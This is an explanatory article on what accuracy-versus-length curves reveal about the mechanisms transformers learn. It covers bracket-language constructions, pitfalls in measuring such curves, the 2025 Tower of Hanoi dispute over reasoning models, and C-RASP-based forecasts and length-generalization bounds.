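# Inferring a transformer's mechanism from how its accuracy changes with input length

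## Background: three ways to solve the same short inputs

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a string of symbols and outputs, for example, a prediction of the next symbol or a yes-or-no verdict on the whole string. Researchers often train a transformer on short strings and then test it on longer ones. The lengths used in training are its trained range, and staying correct beyond that range is called length generalization. Plotting accuracy against the length of the test input gives an accuracy-versus-length curve. Some networks lose accuracy slowly as length increases, some lose most of it at the first length beyond the trained range, and some fail only on certain inputs. The curve's shape is evidence about what computation the network learned.

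Researchers set by convention how far beyond its training lengths a network must stay accurate to count as successful. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trains on strings of up to 50 symbols and requires accuracy beyond 100 symbols to stay close to accuracy within the training range.

### How a transformer processes a string

The input is a sequence of tokens, which in the tasks below are single symbols such as "(" or "1". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network.

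Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. To update position i, it multiplies the query at i with the key at every position j, which gives a score s_j. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

weight on position j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all positions k)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and attention outputs the weighted average of the values. If one score is much higher than the others, nearly all the weight goes to that token, and if all the scores are equal, the output is a plain average. In networks that read from left to right, a mask lets position i attend only to itself and earlier positions.

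The feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Two features of this design matter for longer inputs. Attention averages over tokens instead of summing, so a count comes out divided by the number of tokens. The number of layers is also fixed, so a string of 1,000 tokens gets no more rounds of communication between positions than a string of 10.

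### Position encodings

The attention formula does not include token order. Shuffling the input of an unmasked attention layer only shuffles its output in the same way (Li, 2026, *Position Encoding in Transformers*). A position encoding adds information about each token's position.

The simplest kind is learned absolute encoding, in which the network takes a trained vector for each position from a table and adds it to the token's vector. Its weakness is that strings in the trained range never use the later rows of the table. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, prove that these rows keep their random starting values, or shrink if training includes weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero).

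Relative encodings make the attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. One of them, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty proportional to that distance. Another, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on position only through the difference between the two positions. A rule like "attend to the previous token" is therefore the same at positions 10 and 10,000. A designer can also omit the position encoding. The left-to-right mask still gives the network some information about order, because each position averages over a different number of tokens.

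Relative encodings do not always solve the problem. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) found that rotary encoding did about as poorly on longer inputs as absolute encoding, while networks with no encoding matched or beat the best explicit scheme. Singh and colleagues saw rotary encoding do well, but on a task where the relevant token is always the same distance back. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, state the difference precisely for a single attention unit that uses position alone. In such a unit, a relative encoding carries a rule over to longer inputs if the required distance settles on one value, and copying a string fails this condition because the distance grows with the string. Li adds that the slowest rotations may not complete a full turn within the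 trained range, in which case longer inputs produce angles that did not occur in training.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that rotary encoding is nonetheless the usual choice in large language models. The newest designs are partly moving away from it. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes models such as Kimi K3 that drop explicit position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole input and rely on other layers to supply information about how far apart tokens are.

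### The test tasks

Most of the evidence on these curves comes from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The most useful here are the Dyck languages, which consist of strings of balanced brackets. In Dyck-1, which has one bracket type, the depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A string is balanced if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. Its nesting depth is the largest depth it reaches, which is 1 for "()()()" and 3 for "((()))". Dyck-k has k bracket types, and each closing bracket must match the type of the most recent one still open, so "([)]" is not balanced even though each type balances by itself.

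In the majority task, the network decides whether more than half the symbols in a string of 0s and 1s are 1s. In parity, it decides whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so changing any symbol flips the answer. Modular counting generalizes parity to the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by a number other than 2. In copying, the network reproduces its input.

A few lines of code can produce the right answer to these tasks at any length, so an error at length 500 comes from the network, not the answer key. Experimenters can also vary length and depth separately, which is hard to do with ordinary text. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) uses nearly the same ranges to check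 whether a network has learned the underlying algorithm.

Accuracy on short inputs alone cannot show which mechanism a transformer uses. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) notes that a fixed maximum length makes every language finite, and in principle a large enough table can store any finite language.

### Three networks for one task

Suppose we train a network on all bracket strings of even length from 2 to 12 tokens, with one bracket type, to accept the balanced strings and reject the rest. At least three quite different computations classify all of these strings correctly.

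An averaging network assigns +1 to each opening bracket and −1 to each closing one, then attends equally to all tokens so far. The result at each position is the depth divided by the number of tokens so far, which is 1/3 after "(()". The later layers accept the string if this value never drops below zero and ends at zero. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) devised this construction in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* and found that small trained networks computed something very close to it.

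The averaging network would never fail with exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, and the values it must separate get closer together as strings grow. One surplus closing bracket gives an average of −1/11, or about −0.09, at position 11, but only about −0.0099 at position 101. If the later layers treat anything within 0.01 of zero as zero, the first error comes at 102 tokens, on strings such as fifty copies of "()" followed by ")(". Each extra bit of precision roughly doubles the length that the network can handle. This mechanism is a precision-limited approximation, which fails once inputs are long enough for noise or rounding to merge its values.

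A position-bound lookup network stores a separate entry for each position, which sets how much an opening and a closing bracket count there. Training sets the first twelve entries correctly, to +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, but leaves the entries from 13 onwards at random values. A string of 14 tokens therefore adds two random amounts to the total, which almost never comes to exactly zero, so the network rejects almost every string, including seven copies of "()". If half the test strings are balanced, accuracy drops from 100% at 12 tokens to about 50% at 14.

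Each layer of a cancelling network deletes every adjacent pair "()", ignoring brackets that earlier layers have deleted. The string "()()()" vanishes in one round of deletion. The string "((()))" takes three rounds, shrinking to "(())", then "()", then nothing. The number of rounds equals the nesting depth. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that a transformer with D+1 layers can do this for every string of depth up to D. In each layer, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side, and the layer tests whether the two form a pair.

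No balanced string of 12 tokens nests more than six levels deep, so six cancelling layers are enough for the whole trained range. Unbalanced strings always have brackets left over, so the network correctly rejects them at any length. Its first error comes at 14 tokens, where it wrongly rejects one of the 429 balanced strings, the one with seven opening brackets followed by seven closing ones. The network's method is a depth-capped shortcut, a computation that is right only up to a fixed nesting depth or number of composed steps.

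| Test string | Averaging | Lookup | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "()" seven times (balanced, depth 1) | right | wrong | right |
| Seven "(" then seven ")" (balanced, depth 7) | right | wrong | wrong |
| "()" fifty times, then ")(" (unbalanced) | wrong | right, because it rejects everything this long | right |

### What a curve can rule out

The lookup network is the easiest to exclude. A network that classifies strings of 14 or more tokens as balanced or unbalanced with accuracy well above chance is not using a table that ends at position 12.

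The other two networks are harder to tell apart, because the cancelling network's accuracy need not drop suddenly. Among balanced strings drawn uniformly at random, 99.8% have a depth of six or less at 14 tokens, 99% at 16, about 52% at 40, and under 2% at 100. The cancelling network accepts exactly those with a depth of six or less, so its accuracy declines smoothly with length even though its depth limit is sharp. The averaging network's accuracy can also decline smoothly if the test includes unbalanced strings that miss by a single bracket at various positions. On balanced strings alone, it would score 100% at every length, and the test would not reveal its weakness. An accuracy curve can therefore rule out some mechanisms and make others more likely, but many mechanisms can produce the same curve, and which ones do depends on the test strings.

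Trained networks show the same ambiguity. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets. They left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "())(". On the remaining strings, checking the nesting gives the same answers as comparing the two totals. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. On the excluded strings, some networks applied the nesting rule, others compared totals, and a few with only one layer went by the first symbol.

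Which rule a network learns can depend on small details of the training data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 networks on the same task, and most learned to compare totals while some learned to check nesting. They then trained another 100 with extra examples that were balanced except for two surplus closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject such strings, so the extra examples did not appear to favour either rule, but all 100 of these networks learned to compare totals.

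Delétang and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the number sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. Only assumptions from outside the data can select one. The possibilities are more limited for transformers. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all strings up to a certain length, they must agree on all longer strings too. An accuracy curve is much weaker evidence, since it averages over a sample of strings at each length and may stop well short of that bound. Even two transformers that agree on every string could compute their outputs differently. Besides the cancelling construction, Yao and colleagues give a two-layer network for the same depth-limited brackets that computes the depth at each token and then uses it to find the most recent bracket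 still open.

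## Measuring the curve so that its shape comes from the model

A slope or a cliff in an accuracy-versus-length curve can come from the network's computation or from how researchers score the outputs, combine training runs, choose which run to plot, or generate the test strings. Most effects of these choices are easy to calculate, and researchers can undo most of them afterwards if they keep the result for every test string.

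### Scoring tokens or whole strings

Some tasks have a single output, such as the yes-or-no verdict on a bracket string. Others, such as copying, have one output per token and two common measures of accuracy. Per-token accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, and whole-string accuracy is the share of inputs on which every output is correct.

Suppose a network gets each output right with probability p, independently of the others. For a string with n outputs,

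whole-string accuracy = p^n

If a network gets each token right with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, its whole-string accuracy is 0.61 at 50 tokens, 0.37 at 100 and 0.007 at 500. The curve looks like a gradual decline to zero, although the network makes an average of one error per hundred tokens at every length and its computation hasn't changed. A simple check is to take the nth root of whole-string accuracy at each length n, which here gives 0.99 every time. If accuracy had instead fallen from 0.61 at 50 tokens to 0.05 at 100, the root would have dropped from 0.99 to 0.97, which means three times as many errors per token. The check assumes independent errors, so errors that cluster in the same strings will distort it.

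Per-token accuracy can do the reverse and make an abrupt failure look gradual. A network that copies the first 50 bits of a string correctly and guesses the rest has a whole-string accuracy of 1 at 50 bits, 0.5 at 51 and 0.001 at 60. Beyond 50 bits, its per-token accuracy at length n is 0.5 + 25/n, or 0.92 at 60 bits, 0.75 at 100 and 0.55 at 500.

Delétang and colleagues average per-token accuracy over all test lengths from 41 to 500. Their best transformer scored 62.3% at reversing strings made from two symbols. A network that got the first 40 outputs of every string right and guessed the rest would score about 61%, so we can't tell from the score alone whether their transformer was somewhat accurate at every position or fully accurate on a fixed stretch. In sorting, per-token accuracy can be high even when the output is wrong. A sorted string over five symbols consists of five long blocks,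 so at length 500, a network that puts each of the four boundaries five places off still gets 96% of the tokens right.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) both score by exact match, counting a string as correct only if the output at every step is correct. This is a stricter test of whether a network has learned the algorithm than per-step accuracy, but it exaggerates small error rates on long strings. Plotting both scores and recording where the first error falls in each string corrects for this. If errors occur at a constant rate, the position of the first error varies widely between strings, whereas the copying network above never makes a mistake before position 51.

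### Averaging over runs

Researchers usually train the same network several times from different random starting weights (seeds), and averaging the runs can hide a sharp drop in accuracy. Suppose ten runs each drop from perfect accuracy to zero, the first at length 55, the next at 60, and so on up to 100. The mean falls by ten percentage points every five tokens, which looks like a smooth slope on a plot. At length 77 the mean is 50%, but five runs score 100% and five score zero. A reader who took the mean for the behaviour of one network would wrongly infer a computation that slowly loses precision.

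Error bars show how much runs differ, but not whether accuracy drops abruptly at different lengths or declines gradually at different rates. Delétang and colleagues report means and standard deviations in an appendix, and the spread is sometimes large. On sorting, the mean transformer score over seeds was 35.7%, with a standard deviation of 23.1 points, while the best run reached 91.9%. On a task that amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols match, the mean was 67.7% and the best 96.4%. These gaps suggest that different runs learned different things. If so, the mean curve doesn't describe any of them.

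Averaging over tasks has the same effect. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* includes plots that average first over five runs for each language and then over all the languages in a group. The shaded bands show the spread between languages, so the spread between runs is not visible.

Researchers can fix this by drawing one thin line per run. If there are too many runs for that, they can record the length at which each run's accuracy first falls below a threshold, say halfway between perfect accuracy and chance, and plot the distribution of those lengths.

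### Selecting which run to show

Selecting one run avoids the averaging problem but creates another. Delétang and colleagues report the highest score over ten seeds. For transformers, they also search over three learning rates and five position encodings, so each task's score is the best of 150 runs. They say the maximum better indicates whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. It is a sensible choice for that question, and a failure of the best run is stronger evidence that the architecture can't learn the algorithm than a failure of the average run.

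A success is much weaker evidence of what training usually produces. If one run in a hundred learns a rule that works at all lengths, the best of ten runs will have learned such a rule about 10% of the time, and the best of 150 about 78% of the time. Two studies could therefore get different results on the same task only because one trained more networks. Selecting the best run also lifts scores slightly above chance, even when every run is guessing. The best transformer score on parity was 52.0%, against a mean of 50.4% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is about what the highest of many guessing runs would score.

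Among settings that reach 100% accuracy within the trained range of up to 50 tokens, Huang and colleagues choose the one with the highest accuracy at lengths 51 to 100, and prefer the simplest network if several tie. They then train that setting with several seeds and report the mean of five successful runs, where success means 100% accuracy within the trained range. (They drop this requirement for their largest networks, which often stall at around 99%.) They rightly measure generalization at lengths 101 to 150, because they chose the setting partly for its accuracy at 51 to 100. Their result shows how a well-chosen setting behaves once it has learned the training task, but not how often training fails or how the rejected settings did on longer strings.

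In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory*, the selection is stronger still. Among the settings that are perfect within the trained range, the researchers again choose the one with the highest accuracy on the longest test strings, from 451 to 500 symbols. They then try up to 1,000 random starting points until five runs succeed, and their main plot shows the best of these. A language that still fails is probably hard for the architecture to learn in a general form. For a language that succeeds, the plot shows that training can find a general solution, but not whether it took five attempts or 900. The plot will also tend to leave out one of the shapes of interest, a cliff just past the trained range, if only some settings produce it.

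To infer a mechanism from an accuracy curve, all the points on the curve must come from the same network. Plotting the highest accuracy across runs at each length can mix networks, because the best run at length 60 may not be the best at length 200. Delétang and colleagues plot such a maximum for a recurrent network (one that reads a string token by token) with an added memory. It is better to choose the setting using one set of longer strings, measure the curve on another, and report how many runs failed. The plot should also include the curve of any run whose internals a researcher later inspects.

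### Chance level, class balance and bin width

An accuracy of 62% can mean very different things. Chance is 50% for reversing a string of two symbols, but only 20% for a task in which the network tracks a position on a circle with five places. The best transformers of Delétang and colleagues scored 62.3% on the first and 61.9% on the second. Rescaling makes the difference visible:

accuracy above chance = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

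This gives 0.25 for reversal and 0.52 for the circle. Under whole-string scoring, chance is usually close to zero, since the probability of guessing all 50 bits of a string correctly is 2^−50. "Falls to chance" can mean falling to 50% on one plot and to zero on another, so every plot should include the chance line.

Random guessing is not always the right baseline. For their algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues also train a small network that sees only the current token, and use its score as the baseline. Any improvement a transformer makes over that score must depend on earlier tokens.

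Class balance matters most for yes-or-no tasks. If a researcher tests on uniformly random strings of "(" and ")", only 2.6% are balanced at 14 tokens, 0.6% at 40 and 0.16% at 100. A network that rejects everything would score 97.4%, 99.4% and 99.8% at these lengths. Because this accuracy rises with length, a position-bound lookup that stopped working at 13 tokens and then rejected every string would appear to generalize extremely well. Plotting accuracy separately for balanced and unbalanced strings avoids this problem. An even mix at every length also helps, but separate curves are more informative because a network that always answers "no" produces one curve at zero and the other at 100%.

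Averaging accuracy over wide bins of input length can hide a cliff. Huang and colleagues test in three bins, with lengths up to 50, from 51 to 100 and from 101 to 150. An average of 50% in the middle bin could come from a cliff at 75, a straight decline across the bin, or a sudden drop to 50% at length 51. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory* also uses bins 50 symbols wide, or 100 for networks trained on strings of up to 200. The bins in both papers are good enough to compare tasks, which was their purpose, but too coarse to locate a cliff. Zhou and colleagues summarise many of their tasks with a single test, ten tokens beyond the longest training length, which can't show the shape of the curve. For their counting task, in which the network lists the numbers from a to b, they plot whole curves for several training lengths.

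A practical design is to test every possible length just before and after the end of the trained range, and to space the lengths more widely further out. Each length needs enough strings to keep the sampling error small. With 100 strings and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. With 2,000 strings, the size of Huang and colleagues' test sets, it is about 1 point.

The horizontal axis also needs care, because a string's length can differ from the number of positions it occupies. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory* inserts a separator after each symbol, so a string of 50 symbols occupies about 100 positions. Delétang and colleagues add one blank token for each output, so writing a string out twice takes three times as many positions as the string itself. Some tasks also allow only certain lengths. Balanced brackets need an even number of tokens, and one of the arithmetic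 tasks of Delétang and colleagues needs an odd number, so their generator adds one to any even length it draws. Huang and colleagues start each training string at a random position, so the network is trained on high position numbers even though every training string is short.

### Test strings whose other properties change with length

Longer test strings usually differ from shorter ones in more than length. In random bits, the number of 1s is usually close to half the length, so a test at length 500 contains counts of around 250, which cannot occur in strings of 50. Random bracket strings nest more deeply as they grow, and random strings over a small alphabet contain longer repeated stretches. A network that failed on high counts, deep nesting or repetition would therefore appear to fail on length.

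Sometimes the design of the task causes accuracy to change with length. In the counting task of Zhou and colleagues, both endpoints lie between 0 and 155. A sequence of 20 numbers can start anywhere up to 136, but a sequence of 100 has to start at 56 or below, and one of 150 at 6 or below. In the sorting task of Huang and colleagues, each list contains distinct numbers from a vocabulary of 150. A list of length 150 must contain every number, so the correct output is always the same. In this respect the task gets easier towards the end of the test range, even if other factors make it harder.

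Researchers can control such a property in two ways. They can hold it fixed as length grows, for example by testing strings of 20 to 200 brackets that all have a depth of four. Or they can spread it evenly at each length, as Huang and colleagues do in their parity task, where every number of 1s from zero to the length of the string is equally likely. This makes later comparisons easier because each length has both low and high values. With either method, short and long strings can share only the values that short strings can reach. A string of 40 tokens, for example, cannot contain 100 1s.

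### Limits outside the computation

A language model's long answers can also run into limits unrelated to what it computes, such as a cap on output length. A dispute in 2025 was partly about such limits. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and one wrong move failed the whole answer. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to near zero, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers called this a collapse and took it as a limit on the models' reasoning.

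Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment had caused much of the collapse. The clearest flaw was in a second puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so every model had to score zero at those sizes. In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They describe the change as a response to the puzzle's altered structure at larger sizes and do not say outright that the puzzles they removed were impossible.

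The output limit is a weaker explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, so solutions first exceed the 64,000-token limit at thirteen disks. Eight disks need only about 2,600. The limit can therefore explain failures at thirteen disks or more, sizes that Shojaee and colleagues have since removed, but not a collapse at eight. In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen assumed that the models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would make them reach the limit at six or seven disks. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues instead that the models choose to stop early, quoting one that broke off a solution to avoid making it too long.

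Shojaee and colleagues found that models made wrong moves well before the end of the puzzle, whereas stopping early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Small errors that add up over a long answer, as in the p^n formula above, do not explain the collapse well either. Lawsen rejects that argument because it assumes that models cannot notice their own limits and adapt to them. The puzzle results also count against it. A constant error rate that put the first mistake around move 45 would spoil about half of all five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved those almost perfectly. The error rate therefore rose as the puzzle grew.

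Lawsen also reports, from few trials, that several models were very accurate when asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, but the moves the models wrote out did not improve. These results are compatible because the models could state the procedure but could not reliably write out hundreds of moves by following it.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both complaints on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out the output limit, they asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each request starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most difficulty with four or five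 pairs and a boat for three. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, where Shojaee and colleagues had reported failure. So the Tower of Hanoi collapse remained after the correction, while much of the River Crossing collapse came from impossible puzzles and from treating the number of pairs as a measure of difficulty. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may fail elsewhere or not at all.

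Before plotting such a curve, researchers should use a solver to confirm that every puzzle has a solution, and check that the longest correct answer fits comfortably within the output limit. They should mark sizes that fail either check as untested rather than plot them as zero. They should also check for answers in an unreadable format. Shojaee and colleagues filter out answers that do not follow the requested format, and if long answers break the format more often, the filter removes a different share at each size.

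### What to record for each test string

Researchers can separate most of these effects later if they save one row of data per test string and per run, containing:

- the string, the correct output and, for yes-or-no tasks, the correct class
- its length in symbols, the number of tokens the network processed and the position at which the string started
- the properties that tend to change with length, such as the count of each symbol, the nesting depth and the longest repeated stretch
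- the network's output at every position, the probability it gave to the correct output and the position of the first error
- the seed and settings of the run, its accuracy within the trained range, and whether anyone selected it by its results on longer strings
- for a language model, whether the answer ended by itself, hit the output limit or came in an unreadable format

A researcher can use these rows to redraw the curve for one run, one class or one nesting depth without running the network again. If accuracy at length 80 is 70%, for instance, the rows show whether the failures are spread over all strings or confined to those with more than six open brackets. The saved probabilities can reveal a change before accuracy does. For example, a network may assign the correct answer a probability of 99% at length 40 and only 55% at length 80 while still getting every string right.

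## Stating in advance what curve the task allows

A fall in accuracy beyond the trained range of lengths means different things on different tasks. If a single transformer-style computation could solve the task at every length, a fall means that the model learned a different computation or only an approximation of that one. If no such computation exists, accuracy will probably fall in any training run, so the fall alone is weak evidence about the mechanism. It therefore helps to work out which case applies before plotting accuracy.

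### Programs made of counts and comparisons

C-RASP is a small programming language for answering this question. Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced it in 2024, and Huang and colleagues extended it with limited information about position. A program is a fixed list of lines, each with a value at every position i of the string. True-or-false lines check whether position i holds a given symbol, compare two counts, or combine earlier lines with "and" and "not". Numeric lines count the positions up to i where an earlier line is true, add or subtract counts, or choose between two counts. The program accepts a string if its last true-or-false line is true at the last position.

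Majority takes three lines:

- ones(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 1
- zeros(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 0
- accept(i) = ones(i) is greater than zeros(i)

On "01101" the final counts are 3 and 2, so the program accepts. The same three lines work on a string of a million symbols. A transformer can imitate them even though attention averages instead of summing, because dividing both counts by the same number doesn't change which is larger.

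Huang and colleagues also allow two kinds of position information. A local relation refers to positions at a fixed short distance, such as the one just before i. A periodic relation refers to a repeating pattern, such as every third position. Their program for "contains ab" uses a local relation:

- after_a(i) = position i − 1 holds an a
- pair(i) = position i holds a b, and after_a(i) is true
- pairs(i) = the number of positions up to i where pair is true
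- accept(i) = pairs(i) is at least 1

Some tasks have no program even with these relations. A program can carry only a few counts from the first half of a string to the second, and a count of up to N takes about log N bits. Huang and colleagues prove that a constant multiple of log N bits is always enough to summarise a first half of N symbols. Copying an arbitrary string requires all N symbols, so it has no program, and neither does adding two n-digit numbers. Parity needs only one bit, so this argument does not exclude it, but they prove separately that it has no program. Deciding whether the last non-blank symbol is a b looks trivial, but it has no program either, because counts don't show which symbol came last.

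| Task | Program with counts alone | Program with position relations |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | yes | yes |
| Balanced brackets of one type (Dyck-1) | yes | yes |
| A string of a's has even length | no | yes |
| Parity | no | no |
| The last symbol other than a blank is b | no | no |

Huang and colleagues prove that an idealized learner will succeed on any task with a program. For each n, the learner considers transformers that can read up to n tokens and keeps those that are right on every string of up to n/2 tokens. It then picks one with a nearly minimal penalty, which rises with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the use of position to attend to distant tokens. From some n onwards, the chosen transformer is right on all strings of up to n tokens. This happens because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and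 each wrong one makes a mistake on some string that is in the training set once n is large enough.

Real training uses a sample of strings and does not minimise this penalty. The proof also gives no value for the n at which success begins, and it covers only transformers with learned absolute positional encodings or none. It does not show that transformers must fail on tasks without a program, and the evidence for that half of the forecast is mostly experimental.

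### Testing the forecasts

Huang and colleagues tested the forecasts on 17 regular languages, languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols succeeded at lengths of 101 to 150 only on the 13 languages with a program. Networks without position encoding also succeeded where the program needed only counts. Older ways of ranking languages by difficulty predicted the results much less well.

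Seventeen languages is a small sample, and someone had to find each program or rule it out by hand. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* removes both limits for programs that use only counts. It gives an algorithm that decides, for any regular language, whether such a program exists, and tests the resulting predictions on 125 languages. The networks had no position encoding and, after each symbol, had to output the state of the machine that recognises the language.

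On languages with a program, the selected runs stayed near perfect well beyond the trained range of 50 symbols, in tests of up to 500. On languages without one, accuracy collapsed, usually soon after the trained range ended. Neither training on ten times as much data nor averaging over five successful runs changed the pattern. It also held on 50 more deeply nested languages with training lengths of up to 200.

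Networks generalize on (ab+bbaa)\* but not on (ab+aabb)\*, although the two languages look almost the same. Every string in the first is a chain of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and every string in the second is a chain of "ab" and "aabb".

The difference is in what the network has to store. Suppose it keeps a running count of a's minus b's. In (ab+bbaa)\*, this count goes below zero only inside a "bbaa" block, where it always moves from 0 to −1, −2, −1 and back to 0. These four steps must occur in a fixed order, so a program can keep a total for each and reject the string as soon as one total increases out of order.

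In (ab+aabb)\*, the network must know whether the current block has already contained "aa". After "aab" only a b may follow, but after a block's first a, either symbol may follow. The network cannot tell these cases apart from totals alone, because any number of "ab" blocks may have come earlier. For example, the valid string "aabbaabb" and the invalid string "abaababb" end with the same totals for every kind of step. The answer depends on what happened most recently, as in the task with blanks.

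The forecast also depends on the position encoding. A program with access to the three preceding symbols would recognise (ab+aabb)\*, because every mistake shows up within a window of four symbols or at one end of the string. The networks in this experiment had no position encoding to provide that window, and the separator after each symbol kept them from reading the latest symbol directly.

These networks had no table of positions, so untrained rows in one cannot explain why their accuracy collapsed just past the trained range. A fast collapse is therefore not enough to identify a position-bound lookup. Removing the encoding does not rule out every rule tied to position, though, because the left-to-right mask still lets a network compute roughly where each token is in the sequence.

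Li and Cotterell (2025), however, concluded from their own experiments that transformers also fail on some languages that have C-RASP programs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory* points out that they tested only three such languages, and that they trained networks to accept or reject whole strings instead of making a prediction at each step. Either difference could explain the conflict, but no experiment in the paper separates them. A forecast is therefore safest when the training format is similar to the one used to test it.

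### What a flat curve proves

If accuracy stays near 100% from length 50 to length 500, the network cannot be relying on a lookup that ends at position 50, and it cannot have a depth cap that many of the test strings exceed. But it could still fail at length 5,000, or at length 100 on a kind of string that the test left out.

To show by testing that a network is right at every length, we would need to know how long the test strings must be for correct answers on them to guarantee correct answers on all strings. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no general formula can give this length, even for C-RASP programs whose counts are nested only two deep. For any system of polynomial equations in whole numbers, they build a program that accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution, so it rejects every string if there is no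 solution. A formula for a safe length would let a computer try every string up to that length to decide whether a solution exists, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations. The result also holds for two-layer transformers that do not round inside attention.

This is a worst case over all programs of a given size. Yang and colleagues cite a result by Chen, Ma and Li (2025) that for simpler programs without nested counts, such as the one for majority, the safe length grows only with the square of the largest constant in the program. But this guarantee assumes that the network has learned a program of this kind, which an accuracy curve cannot establish.

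Networks that also round their numbers inside attention do have a computable safe length. Yang and colleagues show that this length can grow exponentially with the number of bits, the width and the number of layers, and that no better bound is possible in the worst case. Their example is a one-layer network with p bits of precision that accepts a string only if it contains at least 2^p a's. With 16 bits, it rejects every string shorter than 65,536 tokens, so tests on those strings cannot distinguish it from a network that rejects everything. Networks that round inside attention are also weaker than C-RASP and cannot compute majority at every length.

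*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* derives explicit formulas for such networks when they have no position encoding. The proof treats a pair of networks as a machine that can never return to a state once it has left it. If the two networks ever disagree, they must do so on some string no longer than the machine's longest chain of states. One formula for that length includes the factor

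V^(d+1)

where V is the number of values that the number format can represent and d is the width of an attention head. With 8-bit numbers and a width of 16, this factor alone is about 10^41. A second formula is sometimes smaller, but any valid bound on the chain must grow at least in proportion to V, which is about four billion for 32-bit numbers. The paper offers these as growth rates and gives no realistic length for a specific model.

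Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, study approximate agreement. They consider one-layer networks whose position information is local or periodic. If two of these agree to within ε on every string of up to N tokens, they agree to within a multiple of ε on all strings. Apart from a constant factor, N is the larger of two terms:

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε²

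Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position pattern, S is the number of symbols and τ is the range of the local relation. With 16 bits, the first term is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and over four billion for a gap of 0.5. Izzo and colleagues note that shorter strings may be enough in practice, because the first term only ensures that attention is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. Their bound for two-layer networks grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

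In one of their tasks, the network had to output the average of every pth symbol. As test strings grew, the error rose and then levelled off above zero. Training on longer strings lowered that level. A flat stretch in a curve can therefore come from a network that makes a small, consistent error.

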